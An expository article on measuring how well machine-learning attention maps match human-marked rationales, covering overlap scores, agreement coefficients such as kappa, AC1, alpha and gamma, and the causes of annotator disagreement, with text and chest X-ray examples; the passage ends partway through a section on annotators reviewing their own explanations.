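# How disagreement among human annotators limits checks on a model's reasoning

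## Checking a model's reasons against marks made by people

Researchers can check whether a machine-learning model decides for good reasons by comparing its evidence with the evidence people would cite. They ask people to mark the part of a text or image that supports a decision, compute which parts of the same item weighed most in the model's decision, and measure how much the two overlap. They use this method on text classifiers, such as those that sort social media posts, and on medical image classifiers, such as those that detect disease in chest X-rays. The main difficulty is that people often mark different parts of the same item, so the result depends on whose marks the researchers use.

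*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from hate speech detection. A post abuses people who favour illegal immigration and Islamic refugees. A classifier labelled it hate speech, giving the most weight to six words: "illegal", "immigration", "islamic", "liberal", "progressives" and "globalists". Of the three people who had marked the evidence in the same post, annotator 1 chose exactly those six words. Annotator 2 left out "illegal", added "culture", "refugees" and "idiot", and thought the post offensive but not hateful. Annotator 3 agreed with annotator 1 on the label but left out "liberal". To grade the classifier's six words, an evaluator must first decide which of these sets to compare them with.

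### What people mark and what a model weighs

An annotator is a person who marks or labels items, such as a paid online worker or a medical specialist. A rationale is the words an annotator marks as evidence for a label. The post above comes from a collection of about 20,000 posts presented in *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, first labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers then highlighted the words or phrases that could justify the label. The team tried to give this second task to the people who had done the first but could not always do so, so some rationales justify a label that somebody else chose. Workers highlighted about five and a half words per post, and the average post in the collection has 23 words.

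For images, the equivalent is a region annotation, which can be a box, an outline or a set of pixels. CheXlocalize, a widely used set of chest X-rays, has outlines. *SHAMSUL* (2023) reports that two board-certified radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, traced each finding by hand in annotation software. They traced only findings already labeled as present, so they had to show where a finding was but not decide whether it was there.

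On the model's side stands the attention map, which assigns a number to each word or pixel according to its importance for the model's output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists the main ways to obtain one:

- Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace a word and record how much the output changes.
- Gradient methods compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numerical representation of each word.
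- LIME fits a simple, readable model to the behaviour of the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single input.
- Shapley methods, which come from game theory, average the contribution of a word over many combinations of the other words.
- Attention weights are numbers that many language models compute anyway, and that govern how much each word draws on every other word.

Here, "attention map" means all of these, not only the last. For images, the most common choice is Grad-CAM, a gradient method that produces a coarse heat map over the picture.

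Even a single method involves choices. The kind of language model that Muscato and colleagues use has many sets of attention weights across its layers. They take one set from one layer and read it in two ways, from the position of a summary marker at the start of the text and as an average over all positions. The average worked better on their English posts, and the summary marker worked better on their Portuguese ones.

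### The common match scores

A match score is any number that measures how closely an attention map fits human annotations. The reference annotation is the human annotation that the map is compared with, whether it comes from one person or is merged from several.

The simplest scores compare two sets. Let A be the words or pixels that the map picks out and B those in the reference annotation. Intersection over union (IoU) divides what they share by everything that either contains:

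IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Token F1 starts from two other fractions. Precision is the share of the model's words that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of the annotator's words that the model also picked out. F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as

F1 = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Researchers in medical imaging know the same quantity as the Dice coefficient. For the six words of the classifier in the opening example, the scores are:

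| Reference annotation | Words marked | Words shared with the classifier | IoU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Annotator 2 | 8 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Annotator 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Muscato and colleagues also show a second classifier, whose map highlights all nine words that any annotator marked. Its IoU is 0.67 against annotator 1, 0.89 against annotator 2 and 0.56 against annotator 3. It scores higher than the first classifier against annotator 2 but lower against the other two.

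Both scores need a set of selected words or pixels, but most maps consist of graded numbers, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Mathew and colleagues keep the five highest-scoring words because human highlights are about that long. For X-rays, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (*MedicalPatchNet*, 2025) use a validation set to find the cut-off for each disease that gives the best IoU with the radiologists' outlines.

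The standard scores for text go back to ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues introduced in 2019 and published in final form in 2020. Earlier research on models that give rationales used different datasets and measures, which made results hard to compare. ERASER put seven datasets with human rationales into one format, with texts ranging from sentence pairs of about 16 words to medical articles of nearly 5,000. DeYoung and colleagues judged requiring exact matches too harsh, since one extra word destroys a match without changing the meaning much. They borrowed IoU from computer vision and counted a predicted passage as a match if its IoU with a human one exceeded 0.5, then computed an F1 score over the matches. Applied to the whole word sets in the table, that threshold would treat the classifier as matching all three annotators. The name "IoU F1" has since become ambiguous.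 Muscato and colleagues describe the threshold in their main text, but their appendix gives the formula 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), which for a single text equals token F1.

ERASER's third score, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), needs no cut-off. It tracks precision and recall as words are added in order of importance. Suppose a text has five words, an annotator marked two of them, and the map ranks those two first and third. Precision is 1 at the first marked word and 2/3 at the second, since two of the top three words are marked. The average, 0.83, is the usual estimate of the area. The worst possible order, with the marked words in fourth and fifth place, would still score about 0.33.

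Whether an AUPRC is good therefore depends on how much of the text people marked. When DeYoung and colleagues assigned importance to words at random, the AUPRC was 0.014 on the long medical articles but 0.594 on a set of short commonsense questions. Attention weights scored 0.606 on those questions, only 0.012 above random.

For images, many researchers use the hit rate, the share of items in which the single highest point of the map falls inside the human region:

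hit rate = items with the peak inside the region / all items

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta and colleagues scored maps this way against the CheXlocalize outlines. Researchers can also compute this figure for people. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria report a hit rate of 0.575 for one X-ray classifier's Grad-CAM maps and 0.888 for radiologists who marked the most representative point of the same findings.

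Unlike the hit rate, IoU depends on the size and shape of the highlighted area, so the two measures can rank maps differently. Wienholt and colleagues built a classifier that scores each patch of an X-ray separately and averages the results. Its patch scores had a mean hit rate of 0.485, compared with 0.325 for Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) applied to a conventional classifier. But on the cases where both the map and the radiologists marked a region, Grad-CAM++ had the higher mean IoU, at 0.238 compared with 0.164 for the patch scores.

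Rank correlation, finally, compares two orderings. If n words or regions have no tied ranks and d is the difference between the two ranks of each, Spearman's coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If a person and a map rank four regions and differ only in the order of the top two, the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is 2 and ρ is 0.8. A single annotator's highlights only separate marked words from unmarked ones, so the human ranking usually has to come from several people, for instance from the share of annotators who marked each word. Chapagai and colleagues use the coefficient to compare maps with one another, without a human ranking.

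### Why an overseer would want such a score

Accuracy measures how often a model's answers are right, but a right answer can rest on the wrong evidence. Wienholt and colleagues cite two examples from chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues found that a network for detecting pneumonia sometimes relied on the "L" and "R" markers that label the sides of the body. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks for detecting COVID-19 used such markers, or the brightness of the image border, instead of signs of disease. Wienholt and colleagues found a similar shortcut. In one X-ray that their models wrongly classified as showing a collapsed lung, all the maps they tried highlighted a chest tube, which is a treatment for the condition, not a sign of it.

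They also offer a thought experiment in which every X-ray with a fracture carries an "R" and every X-ray without one carries an "L". A network that read only the letter would make no mistakes. No test on data from the same source would reveal this shortcut, but an accurate map of what the network used would.

Text classifiers show a milder form of the same problem. Mathew and colleagues show a hateful post that four classifiers labeled correctly, though each gave the most weight to different words. A fifth, built on the language model BERT, gave weight to several of the words that annotators had marked but chose the wrong label. Neither the label nor the weighted words can be inferred from the other, which is a reason to check both.

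In hospitals, software shows a heat map beside each prediction on the assumption, according to Chapagai and colleagues, that a reader will notice when the highlighted area is in the wrong place. A match score can make the same check on thousands of items without a specialist at the screen. In *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) argue that developers optimise whatever a benchmark measures, and that measuring accuracy alone rewards shortcuts. They propose that standard benchmarks also require classifiers to reproduce human rationales, to test whether they succeed "for the right reasons".

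### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the plausibility of an explanation of a model's decision as how convincing it is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

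Jacovi and Goldberg think it dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

Match scores measure plausibility only indirectly. Sun describes agreement with human highlights as a common proxy for it. A direct measurement would show people the explanation and ask whether it convinces them, whereas a match score compares the explanation with marks that people made without seeing it. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model itself, such as deleting the words the explanation highlights to see whether the output changes. ERASER has separate measures for the two properties.

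### The argument behind the practice

People who treat a match score as evidence about a model's reasons rely on an argument they seldom state in full. It has four steps, the last of which is meant to follow from the first three.

1. People's marks show the evidence that a good judge would use. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, explain the appeal of this idea. In language tasks the correct labels usually come from people in the first place, so it seems natural to accept people's reasons as authoritative too.

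2. There is one such set of evidence for each item. Without this premise a map would have as many scores as there are annotators, as in the table above. Muscato and colleagues observe that earlier methods for training classifiers on human rationales assume a single correct rationale and obtain it by majority vote. In the opening example a majority vote yields "illegal", "immigration", "islamic", "liberal", "progressives" and "globalists", and the first classifier gets a perfect score.

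3. The attention map shows what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg treat heat maps as claims about which parts of the input mattered more than others to the model's decision. They add that the use of such maps presupposes that the parts contribute independently of one another, an assumption they report without necessarily endorsing it.

4. A higher match score therefore means better reasons. If the map shows what the model used, and the reference annotation shows what a good judge would use, then the overlap between them measures how far the model decided as a good judge would. Some researchers act on this premise as well as measuring by it: Mathew and colleagues trained classifiers to bring their attention weights closer to the human highlights, in the hope that the models would then decide more as people do.

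## Measuring how far two annotators agree

Researchers can test the second premise of that argument, that each item has one set of evidence, without a model. They have two or more people annotate the same items independently, then measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how closely the annotations of each item match. Statisticians designed the standard measures for people who sort items into categories, so these measures suit labels better than marks in a text or an image.

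### Agreement on labels

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label:

P_o = items with the same label / all items

The weakness of raw agreement is that raters who ignore the items still agree some of the time. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, give the arithmetic for yes-or-no ratings. Two raters who each say "yes" to half the items, independently of each other, agree on 50% of them on average. If each says "yes" to 90%, they agree on 82% on average. A raw agreement of 80% is therefore well above chance in the first case. In the second it is the lowest possible, because each rater says "no" to only 10% of the items, so they can disagree on at most 20%.

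Most corrections for chance have the same form:

coefficient = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_e is the agreement expected by chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. The coefficients are based on different assumptions about how an annotator would label at random.

Cohen's kappa (κ), from 1960, compares two annotators. It assumes that each would keep their own rate of using a label but apply it to items at random. If the annotators say "yes" to shares p_A and p_B of the items, then

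P_e = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) had two trained annotators read 50 news articles for nine "triggers", features of writing that exploit a reader's mental shortcuts. One annotator found the trigger "negativity bias" in 24 articles and the other in 11, so P_e is 0.48 × 0.22 + 0.52 × 0.78, or 0.51. The published kappa of 0.47 implies that they agreed on 37 articles. Given those totals, they could agree on 37 only if the first annotator marked all 11 of the articles that the second did. The two differed in how much negativity they required, as Fettach and De Bie note, and not in which articles seemed most negative.

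Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, handles more than two annotators. If n people label item i and n_ij of them choose category j, the agreement on that item is the share of pairs of annotators who agree:

P_i = Σ_j n_ij (n_ij − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Two of the three annotators of the post about immigration called it hateful and one called it offensive, so one of the three pairs of annotators agrees and P_i is 1/3. P_o is the average of P_i over all items. Fleiss calculated chance agreement, P_e, as though all annotators drew their labels at random from one common pool. If p_j is the share of all labels that fall in category j, then P_e = Σ p_j².

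With two annotators, this is equivalent to Scott's pi, an older coefficient. For negativity bias, the pooled rate is 0.35, P_e is 0.545 and the coefficient is 0.43, compared with 0.47 under Cohen's formula. Pooling counts the gap between the two annotators' rates as disagreement, whereas Cohen's formula treats it as a personal habit.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

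D_o is the average distance between labels that different annotators gave to the same item. D_e is the average distance between labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. For plain categories, the distance is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they do not. For numerical ratings, it can be the squared difference. In *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures, James (2026) attributes alpha's popularity to this flexibility and to its tolerance of missing labels. For plain categories, alpha differs only slightly from Scott's pi, according to the manual for GATE, a program for annotating text.

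### Rare labels and the dispute over kappa

In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti described two ways in which kappa can mislead. The better known is the prevalence problem, in which kappa can be low when one label is rare, even though the annotators nearly always agree. Fettach and De Bie encountered this problem with a trigger called the bandwagon effect, which one annotator found in three of the 50 articles and the other in four. The annotators agreed on 45 articles, but the agreement expected by chance, P_e, was 0.87, so kappa was only 0.23.

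*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* has a starker example. Two examiners rated 60 eyes "yes" or "no" and agreed on 53, with 52 rated "yes" and one rated "no". Kappa was 0.18. Kappa would have been 0.77 if the agreements had been split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", with the same seven disagreements.

The second problem is that kappa can rise when two annotators use a label at more different rates, even if their raw agreement stays the same. Suppose two people agree on 60 of 100 items. If one says "yes" to 60 items and the other to 70, kappa is 0.13. If the other says "yes" to only 30, kappa is 0.26.

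Gwet's AC1, introduced in 2001, is a reply to the prevalence problem. Gwet assumed that annotators are certain about some items and flip a fair coin on the rest, so agreement by chance can arise only where at least one of them is guessing. Nobody can observe how often that happens. Gwet estimated it from the average rate π of "yes" answers, on the reasoning that an even split may be a sign of guessing, and arrived at

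P_e = 2π(1 − π)

This can never exceed 0.5, and it shrinks as a label becomes rarer. For the bandwagon effect it is 0.13, which makes AC1 0.89.

Vach and Gerke object that 2π(1 − π) is also the probability that two independent raters with the same rate *disagree*. AC1 therefore rises as the ratings become more imbalanced, even though imbalance should make a reader more cautious about high raw agreement. In their example, two raters each say "yes" 90% of the time and agree as little as those rates allow, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11. Vach and Gerke also think critics have exaggerated kappa's problems.

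The bandwagon figures support them. The published counts imply that at least one annotator saw the effect in six articles, but both saw it in only one. A coefficient of 0.23 describes that better than 0.89. But kappa is unstable here, since it would have been 0.54 if both annotators had seen the effect in two articles instead of one.

The choice between the two coefficients can decide whether a model passes a test. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write sentences for psycholinguistic experiments. The sentences come in sets of four, each with a different person in the same scene, such as a goalie or a ballerina catching a football. Researchers might later turn the sentences into pictures, so eight annotators and the language model GPT-5.1 judged whether the two people in each of 180 pairs would look alike. The test was whether the model agreed with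 the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

| Coefficient | Between two people | Between model and person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.407 | 0.113 | Fail |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.747 | 0.774 | Pass |

A rough calculation suggests why. If each average came from a single pair of raters with equal rates, raw agreement would be about 0.82 in both comparisons, and people would call about 18% of pairs alike. A model that never called a pair alike would then have a kappa of 0 with a human annotator but an AC1 of about 0.78, which is higher than the AC1 between two people. So AC1 is a poor measure of whether the model can find the rare pairs that people confuse. Baghel and colleagues accept neither result and treat the task as unvalidated, because the annotators had only text and each had to imagine what the people looked like.

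### "Moderate", "substantial" and other conventions

Many papers describe a coefficient with a word. The usual scale comes from Landis and Koch in 1977, and Altman published a variant in 1991. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, a University of York teaching page, compares the two. Both scales divide the range from 0 to 1 into five bands, each 0.2 wide. Landis and Koch call the bands, from lowest to highest, "slight", "fair", "moderate", "substantial" and "almost perfect", and they call values below 0 "poor". Altman keeps "fair" and "moderate" but calls the lowest band "poor" and the top two "good" and "very good".

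The boundaries are arbitrary, with no basis in theory or experiment. Landis and Koch acknowledged this, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but still recommended the scale as a guideline. In the ophthalmology example, the same raw agreement is "slight" or "substantial" depending on how common the feature is. The label also depends on the formula. Annotators in the STRIVE study rated the plausibility of each sentence on a four-point scale, and their average kappa was 0.529, or "moderate". A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.806 for the same ratings, at the boundary of "almost perfect".

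Researchers also apply these labels to coefficients they were not meant for. *Asian hate speech detection on Twitter during COVID-19* states that Fleiss' kappa has no formal interpretation, then uses the bands for two raters. Vach and Gerke warn against applying the bands to AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. James recommends reporting a confidence interval with any coefficient, and adds that high agreement shows only that annotators are consistent, since people who follow the same bad guideline will also agree.

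### The same marks in a longer text

A researcher can apply these coefficients to a rationale by treating each word as an item with two possible labels, marked and unmarked. Suppose two annotators each mark four words of a 20-word text, and two of those words are the same. They agree on the two words they both marked and the 14 that neither marked, so raw agreement is 16/20, or 0.80. Each annotator marks a fifth of the words, so P_e is 0.2² + 0.8², or 0.68, and kappa is 0.12/0.32, or 0.375.

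Now suppose the same marks are in a text of 200 words, which adds 180 words that neither annotator marked.

| Measure | 20-word text | 200-word text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.375 | 0.49 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| IoU | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Token F1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Raw agreement and AC1 approach 1 as unmarked words are added to the text, even if the annotators disagree about which few words to mark, so neither measure is much use when marks are sparse. IoU and F1 stay the same because they ignore words that nobody marked. Kappa rises from "fair" to "moderate" and gets closer to F1.

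It does so because kappa is F1 with a correction for chance. When both annotators mark the same share p of the words,

κ = (F1 − p) / (1 − p)

and p is the F1 that they would get on average by scattering their marks at random. In the short text p is 0.2 and in the long one it is 0.02. As the unmarked background grows, p approaches zero and kappa approaches F1, here 0.50.

The same holds when the annotators mark different amounts. Let a be the number of words that both marked, b and c the numbers that only one of them marked, and d the number that neither did. Then

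κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

As d grows, the terms without d become negligible and kappa approaches 2a / (2a + b + c), which is F1. Hripcsak and Rothschild pointed this out in 2005, and Evans (2025) gives a numerical example in *F-measure*. With a = 227, b = 31 and c = 50, F1 is 0.849. Kappa is 0.675 when d is 192 and approaches 0.849 as d increases.

F1 therefore needs little correction for chance agreement when people mark a sentence or two in a long document, but it needs more for short texts. In the posts that Mathew and colleagues collected, workers highlighted about five and a half of 23 words, so two people marking that many words at random would have an F1 of about 0.24.

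### Marks come in phrases and regions

Kappa calculates chance agreement as if annotators marked each word independently. But people mark phrases, and once someone has marked the first word of a phrase, marking the next is hardly a separate decision. The same is true of pixels. Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski (2016), in *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation*, assume that marked pixels form connected segments rather than appearing singly.

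This affects how much evidence of agreement an overlap provides. If each annotator in the 20-word example marks four separate words at random, they share two or more in 16% of cases. If each marks one unbroken four-word phrase at random, they do so in 27%. An analysis that treats the words as independent will therefore overstate the evidence of agreement. The error will be far larger for an image, where one outline may contain thousands of pixels.

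Annotators also have to decide where each mark begins and ends. In *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) give the example of two annotators marking place names in the sentence "I visited the NIH campus in MD". One marks "the NIH campus" and "MD" separately, and the other marks "the NIH campus in MD" as a single place. They share four words, so token F1 is 0.89. If only identical phrases count, F1 is 0. Both figures are correct, but the first measures overlap in words and the second measures agreement on whole phrases.

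Counting phrases instead of words also leaves kappa without a clear value for d, the number of items neither annotator marked. A 20-word text contains 210 possible unbroken phrases, and it is unclear how many of them the annotators should get credit for leaving unmarked. *Annotation of Emotion Carriers in Personal Narratives* (2020) therefore rejects kappa for phrases that carry emotion in personal stories and uses positive agreement, which has the same formula as F1. It also uses a "soft" F1 that gives partial credit for overlaps, such as when one annotator marks the German for "excitement" and another marks the German for "positive excitement".

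Fettach and De Bie tried to settle boundaries in advance by telling their annotators to mark the shortest unbroken fragment whose removal would eliminate the trigger. Token F1 still averaged only 0.50. Triggers with higher agreement on presence did not necessarily have higher agreement on location. Of the nine triggers, hindsight bias had the highest kappa for presence in an article (0.63) and the lowest F1 for location (0.33).

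Annotators who agree on a label can also have different reasons for choosing it. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the explanations people gave when judging whether one sentence follows from another and sorted them into eight kinds of reasoning. When all four annotators chose the same label for an item, their average agreement on the kind of reasoning was 0.76 in one dataset and 0.62 in another. A high kappa for labels therefore cannot replace a comparison of the annotators' marks.

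In images, the boundary problem is worst for thin targets. Lampert and colleagues found very low agreement on linear structures. If two people trace the same one-pixel-wide line and one trace is a pixel to the left of the other along its whole length, their IoU is 0.

### Measures built for spans

In 1995 Krippendorff extended alpha to spans, which are unbroken stretches of text. His unitizing alpha measures how far the annotators' segments differ, including the unmarked gaps. To estimate disagreement by chance, he joined all the annotations of a text into one sequence, shifted a copy of it step by step around a loop and compared segments at each shift. A 2016 version compares segments from different annotators across the whole dataset.

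Li and colleagues criticise both versions. They argue that the shifting method is sensitive to where the marked passages lie, and that the later one mixes texts in which chance agreement may differ. They also object to the role of the gaps when marked passages are rare. In one of their simulations, the reference annotation has five short spans of three words and one long span of 16. One annotator finds all the short spans and misses the long one, while another does the reverse. Their token F1 scores are similar, at 0.65 and 0.68. One form of unitizing alpha gives 0.29 to the first and 0.91 to the second, while another gives 0.25 and 0.32, so anyone reporting alpha for spans has to specify which form they used.

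Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier published a different measure, gamma (γ), in 2015. It first decides which of one annotator's spans corresponds to which of the other's. *Seshat* (2020), which describes a tool for annotating speech recordings, gives the distance between two spans u and v as

d(u, v) = [(|start_u − start_v| + |end_u − end_v|) / (length_u + length_v)]²

A second distance is 0 if the spans have the same category and 1 if they do not. For "the NIH campus" and "the NIH campus in MD", the starts coincide, the ends are two words apart and the lengths add up to eight, so the distance is (2/8)², or 0.06. For "MD" and the long span it is (4/6)², or 0.44. Gamma looks for the pairing with the least total distance, which it calls disorder, and may leave a span unpaired at a fixed cost. It then compares this disorder with the amount expected from random annotations:

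γ = 1 − observed disorder / expected disorder

Gamma can thus treat two slightly shifted phrases as one piece of evidence and still penalise the shift. But *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) notes that gamma is undefined when either annotator marks nothing, so researchers have to skip those texts. This excludes some of the sharpest disagreements in a dataset, where one person saw evidence and the other saw none. Like the other span measures, gamma has no accepted scale for describing its scores in words. James advises comparing such scores only with one another, within the same task.

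Li and colleagues propose a simpler correction. They keep the number and length of each annotator's spans, move the spans to random positions, and calculate the average F1 that results. The corrected score is

corrected F1 = (F1 − chance F1) / (1 − chance F1)

If each annotator's four marked words in the worked example form one phrase, chance F1 is 0.22 in the 20-word text and 0.02 in the 200-word text. The corrected scores, 0.36 and 0.49, are close to kappa's 0.375 and 0.49, but this method compares phrases with phrases and extends naturally to regions in an image.

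### Moving a region to see what its position contributes

The equivalent for images is a position control, a copy of a marked region of the same size, placed elsewhere in the image. The evaluator scores the original and the copy against the same reference annotation, and the difference shows how much the original's position raised its score. This works for comparing two annotators or a model with an annotator.

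IoU needs to be compared with chance because large regions overlap easily. Suppose two regions each cover half of an image, with pixels chosen independently at random. On average they share a quarter of the image and together cover three quarters, which gives an IoU of 0.33. That value is no better than chance for these regions, even though it matches the IoU in the worked example, where two people picked out two of the same words from 200.

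Comparing a region with a randomly placed copy corrects for its size but not for the fact that many targets appear in nearly the same place in every image. The heart does so on chest X-rays, and the main subject of a photograph is often near the middle. A region drawn from habit, without looking at the image, would beat the randomly placed copy. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) therefore uses three controls, adapted from research on ordinary photographs, which shift the model's own box, put it at a random position or put it at the centre of the image. For each disease, Qiu compares the model with whichever control scores best. For an enlarged heart, a control passed the overlap test in every case.

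The comparison tests only the box's position. The copy is the same size as the original, so if the original is far too large, the copy is too, and a good result against it does not show that the size was right. The result also depends on where the copy is placed. A copy that lands outside the body is easy to beat, and one that still overlaps the target scores higher than it should.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) had to deal with the second difficulty when using the same idea to test a model's behaviour instead of its overlap with human marks. The study blacks out the region a radiologist marked, then blacks out a rectangle of the same size at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest, and compares how often the model's answer changes. The mirrored rectangle could stay where it was in 322 of 452 cases. In most of the others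 it would have overlapped the marked region, so it had to be moved further away.

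## Why annotators differ: mistakes, drawing habits, ambiguity and viewpoint

A low agreement coefficient shows that two annotators marked different things, but not why. An evaluator needs to know the reason because some disagreements disappear when annotators check their work or follow a clearer rule, while others remain however careful they are.

### Four sources and how to tell them apart

Researchers have drawn up many lists of causes, several of which *Beyond Consensus* (2026) summarises. For people who mark evidence, four are worth separating:

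- Slips: an annotator misreads the item or selects the wrong words, and would withdraw the mark on seeing it again.
- Drawing habits: two annotators have the same evidence in mind, but one marks it tightly and the other generously. Instructions often leave this choice open.
- Ambiguity: the item allows more than one reading, so careful people can reach different ones.
- Viewpoint and expertise: annotators differ in values, knowledge or standards, and so they differ in the same direction on item after item.

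To test for mistakes, a researcher can show annotators their own marks again after a delay. To detect a drawing habit, the researcher can use containment, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the smaller mark. Suppose a film review reads "The plot is dull and the acting is truly terrible". One annotator marks "terrible" and another marks "the acting is truly terrible". Their IoU is 0.2, but containment is 1 because the short mark is entirely inside the long one. If the second annotator had marked "dull" instead, both figures would be 0, which would suggest that the two relied on different evidence. A rule about how much to mark should resolve the first disagreement but not the second. Radiologists have the first kind of disagreement when some outline a finding tightly and others outline the same finding generously.

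Separating ambiguity from viewpoint takes more data, ideally including repeated annotation of the same items. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research:

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Y_ijt is the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t, and μ_j is the true label. The other terms are errors: β_j comes from the item's difficulty, ρ_i from a lasting tendency of the annotator, and σ_ijt from passing conditions such as tiredness. In one example, an annotator twice accepts the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures and another twice rejects it, a difference Chew and colleagues attribute to medical expertise. In another example, a single annotator first accepts and later rejects the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is. The two cases could have looked the same if each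 person had judged each claim only once. The equation assumes a single true label, but Chew and colleagues also give a version for subjective tasks in which each annotator has their own true label.

| Source | What sets it apart | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The annotator withdraws the mark on review | Review, or more annotators if their slips are independent |
| Drawing habit | One mark lies inside the other, and a shared rule closes the gap | Clearer instructions |
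| Ambiguity | New annotators also split on the item, and some accept both readings | Instructions or context, if they supply what is missing |
| Viewpoint or expertise | The same person leans the same way on many items and on repeats | Training, for gaps in knowledge; for values, only a decision about whose view counts |

### Recruitment and instructions

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how far rationales depend on the annotators and their instructions. They used 100 film review sentences and 100 multiple-choice commonsense questions, all with clear, correct answers to keep ambiguity low. For each item, three Mechanical Turk workers saw the answer and marked the words that supported it.

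Chiang and Lee first recruited workers by approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that employers had accepted. With a minimum of 80%, about 17% of the submissions for the common-sense questions had no marked words, although the instructions did not allow this. With a minimum of 95%, the figure was about 1.7%. But at every level some workers marked only the first word, or mostly punctuation and words such as "the". Some workers with Amazon's "Master" qualification did the same. Adding more such workers would not necessarily help, because a majority vote cancels errors only if people make different ones, and several workers who all mark the first word can outvote a careful one.

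For the second experiment, Chiang and Lee hand-picked reliable workers and gave them seven different instructions. Four asked, in slightly different words, for the words or parts that "support" the answer or are "critical" for it. Two added examples, one set with short marks and one with long marks. The last told workers to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer. They then computed attention maps for a classifier and scored them against each set of rationales. The table gives the results for film reviews and two gradient methods. The plain gradient method measures sensitivity at the actual input, and integrated gradients adds up sensitivities along a path from a blank input to the actual input.

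| Instruction | Share of words marked | Kappa, plain gradient | Kappa, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Examples of short marks | 36% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Examples of long marks | 45% | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Integrated gradients scores higher than the plain gradient under the removal rule and lower under the other two instructions, although the classifier and reviews are the same throughout. Part of the effect comes from the scoring. Chiang and Lee selected about as many words from each map as people had marked on average, so they selected more words when people marked more.

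The removal rule also produced the highest agreement between workers on film reviews. Agreement was much lower under the vague instructions, and adding examples did not raise it. Most of these patterns did not appear with the common-sense questions, where agreement was higher overall. Chiang and Lee suggest that people share common sense more than opinions about films. A precise rule does not guarantee agreement, as Fettach and De Bie found with a similar rule for news articles.

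### Asking annotators to review their own reasons

Even annotators who follow instructions make mistakes, and the annotations alone do not show which ones are mistakes. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, therefore had annotators explain their labels and later judge the explanations. The task was natural language inference, in which annotators read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

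Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators each label 500 sentence pairs. The annotators could give a pair more than one label but had to explain each label in one sentence, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, all four reviewed every explanation, including their own, without seeing who wrote it, and judged whether it made sense for the label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it for that pair judged that their own explanation made sense.

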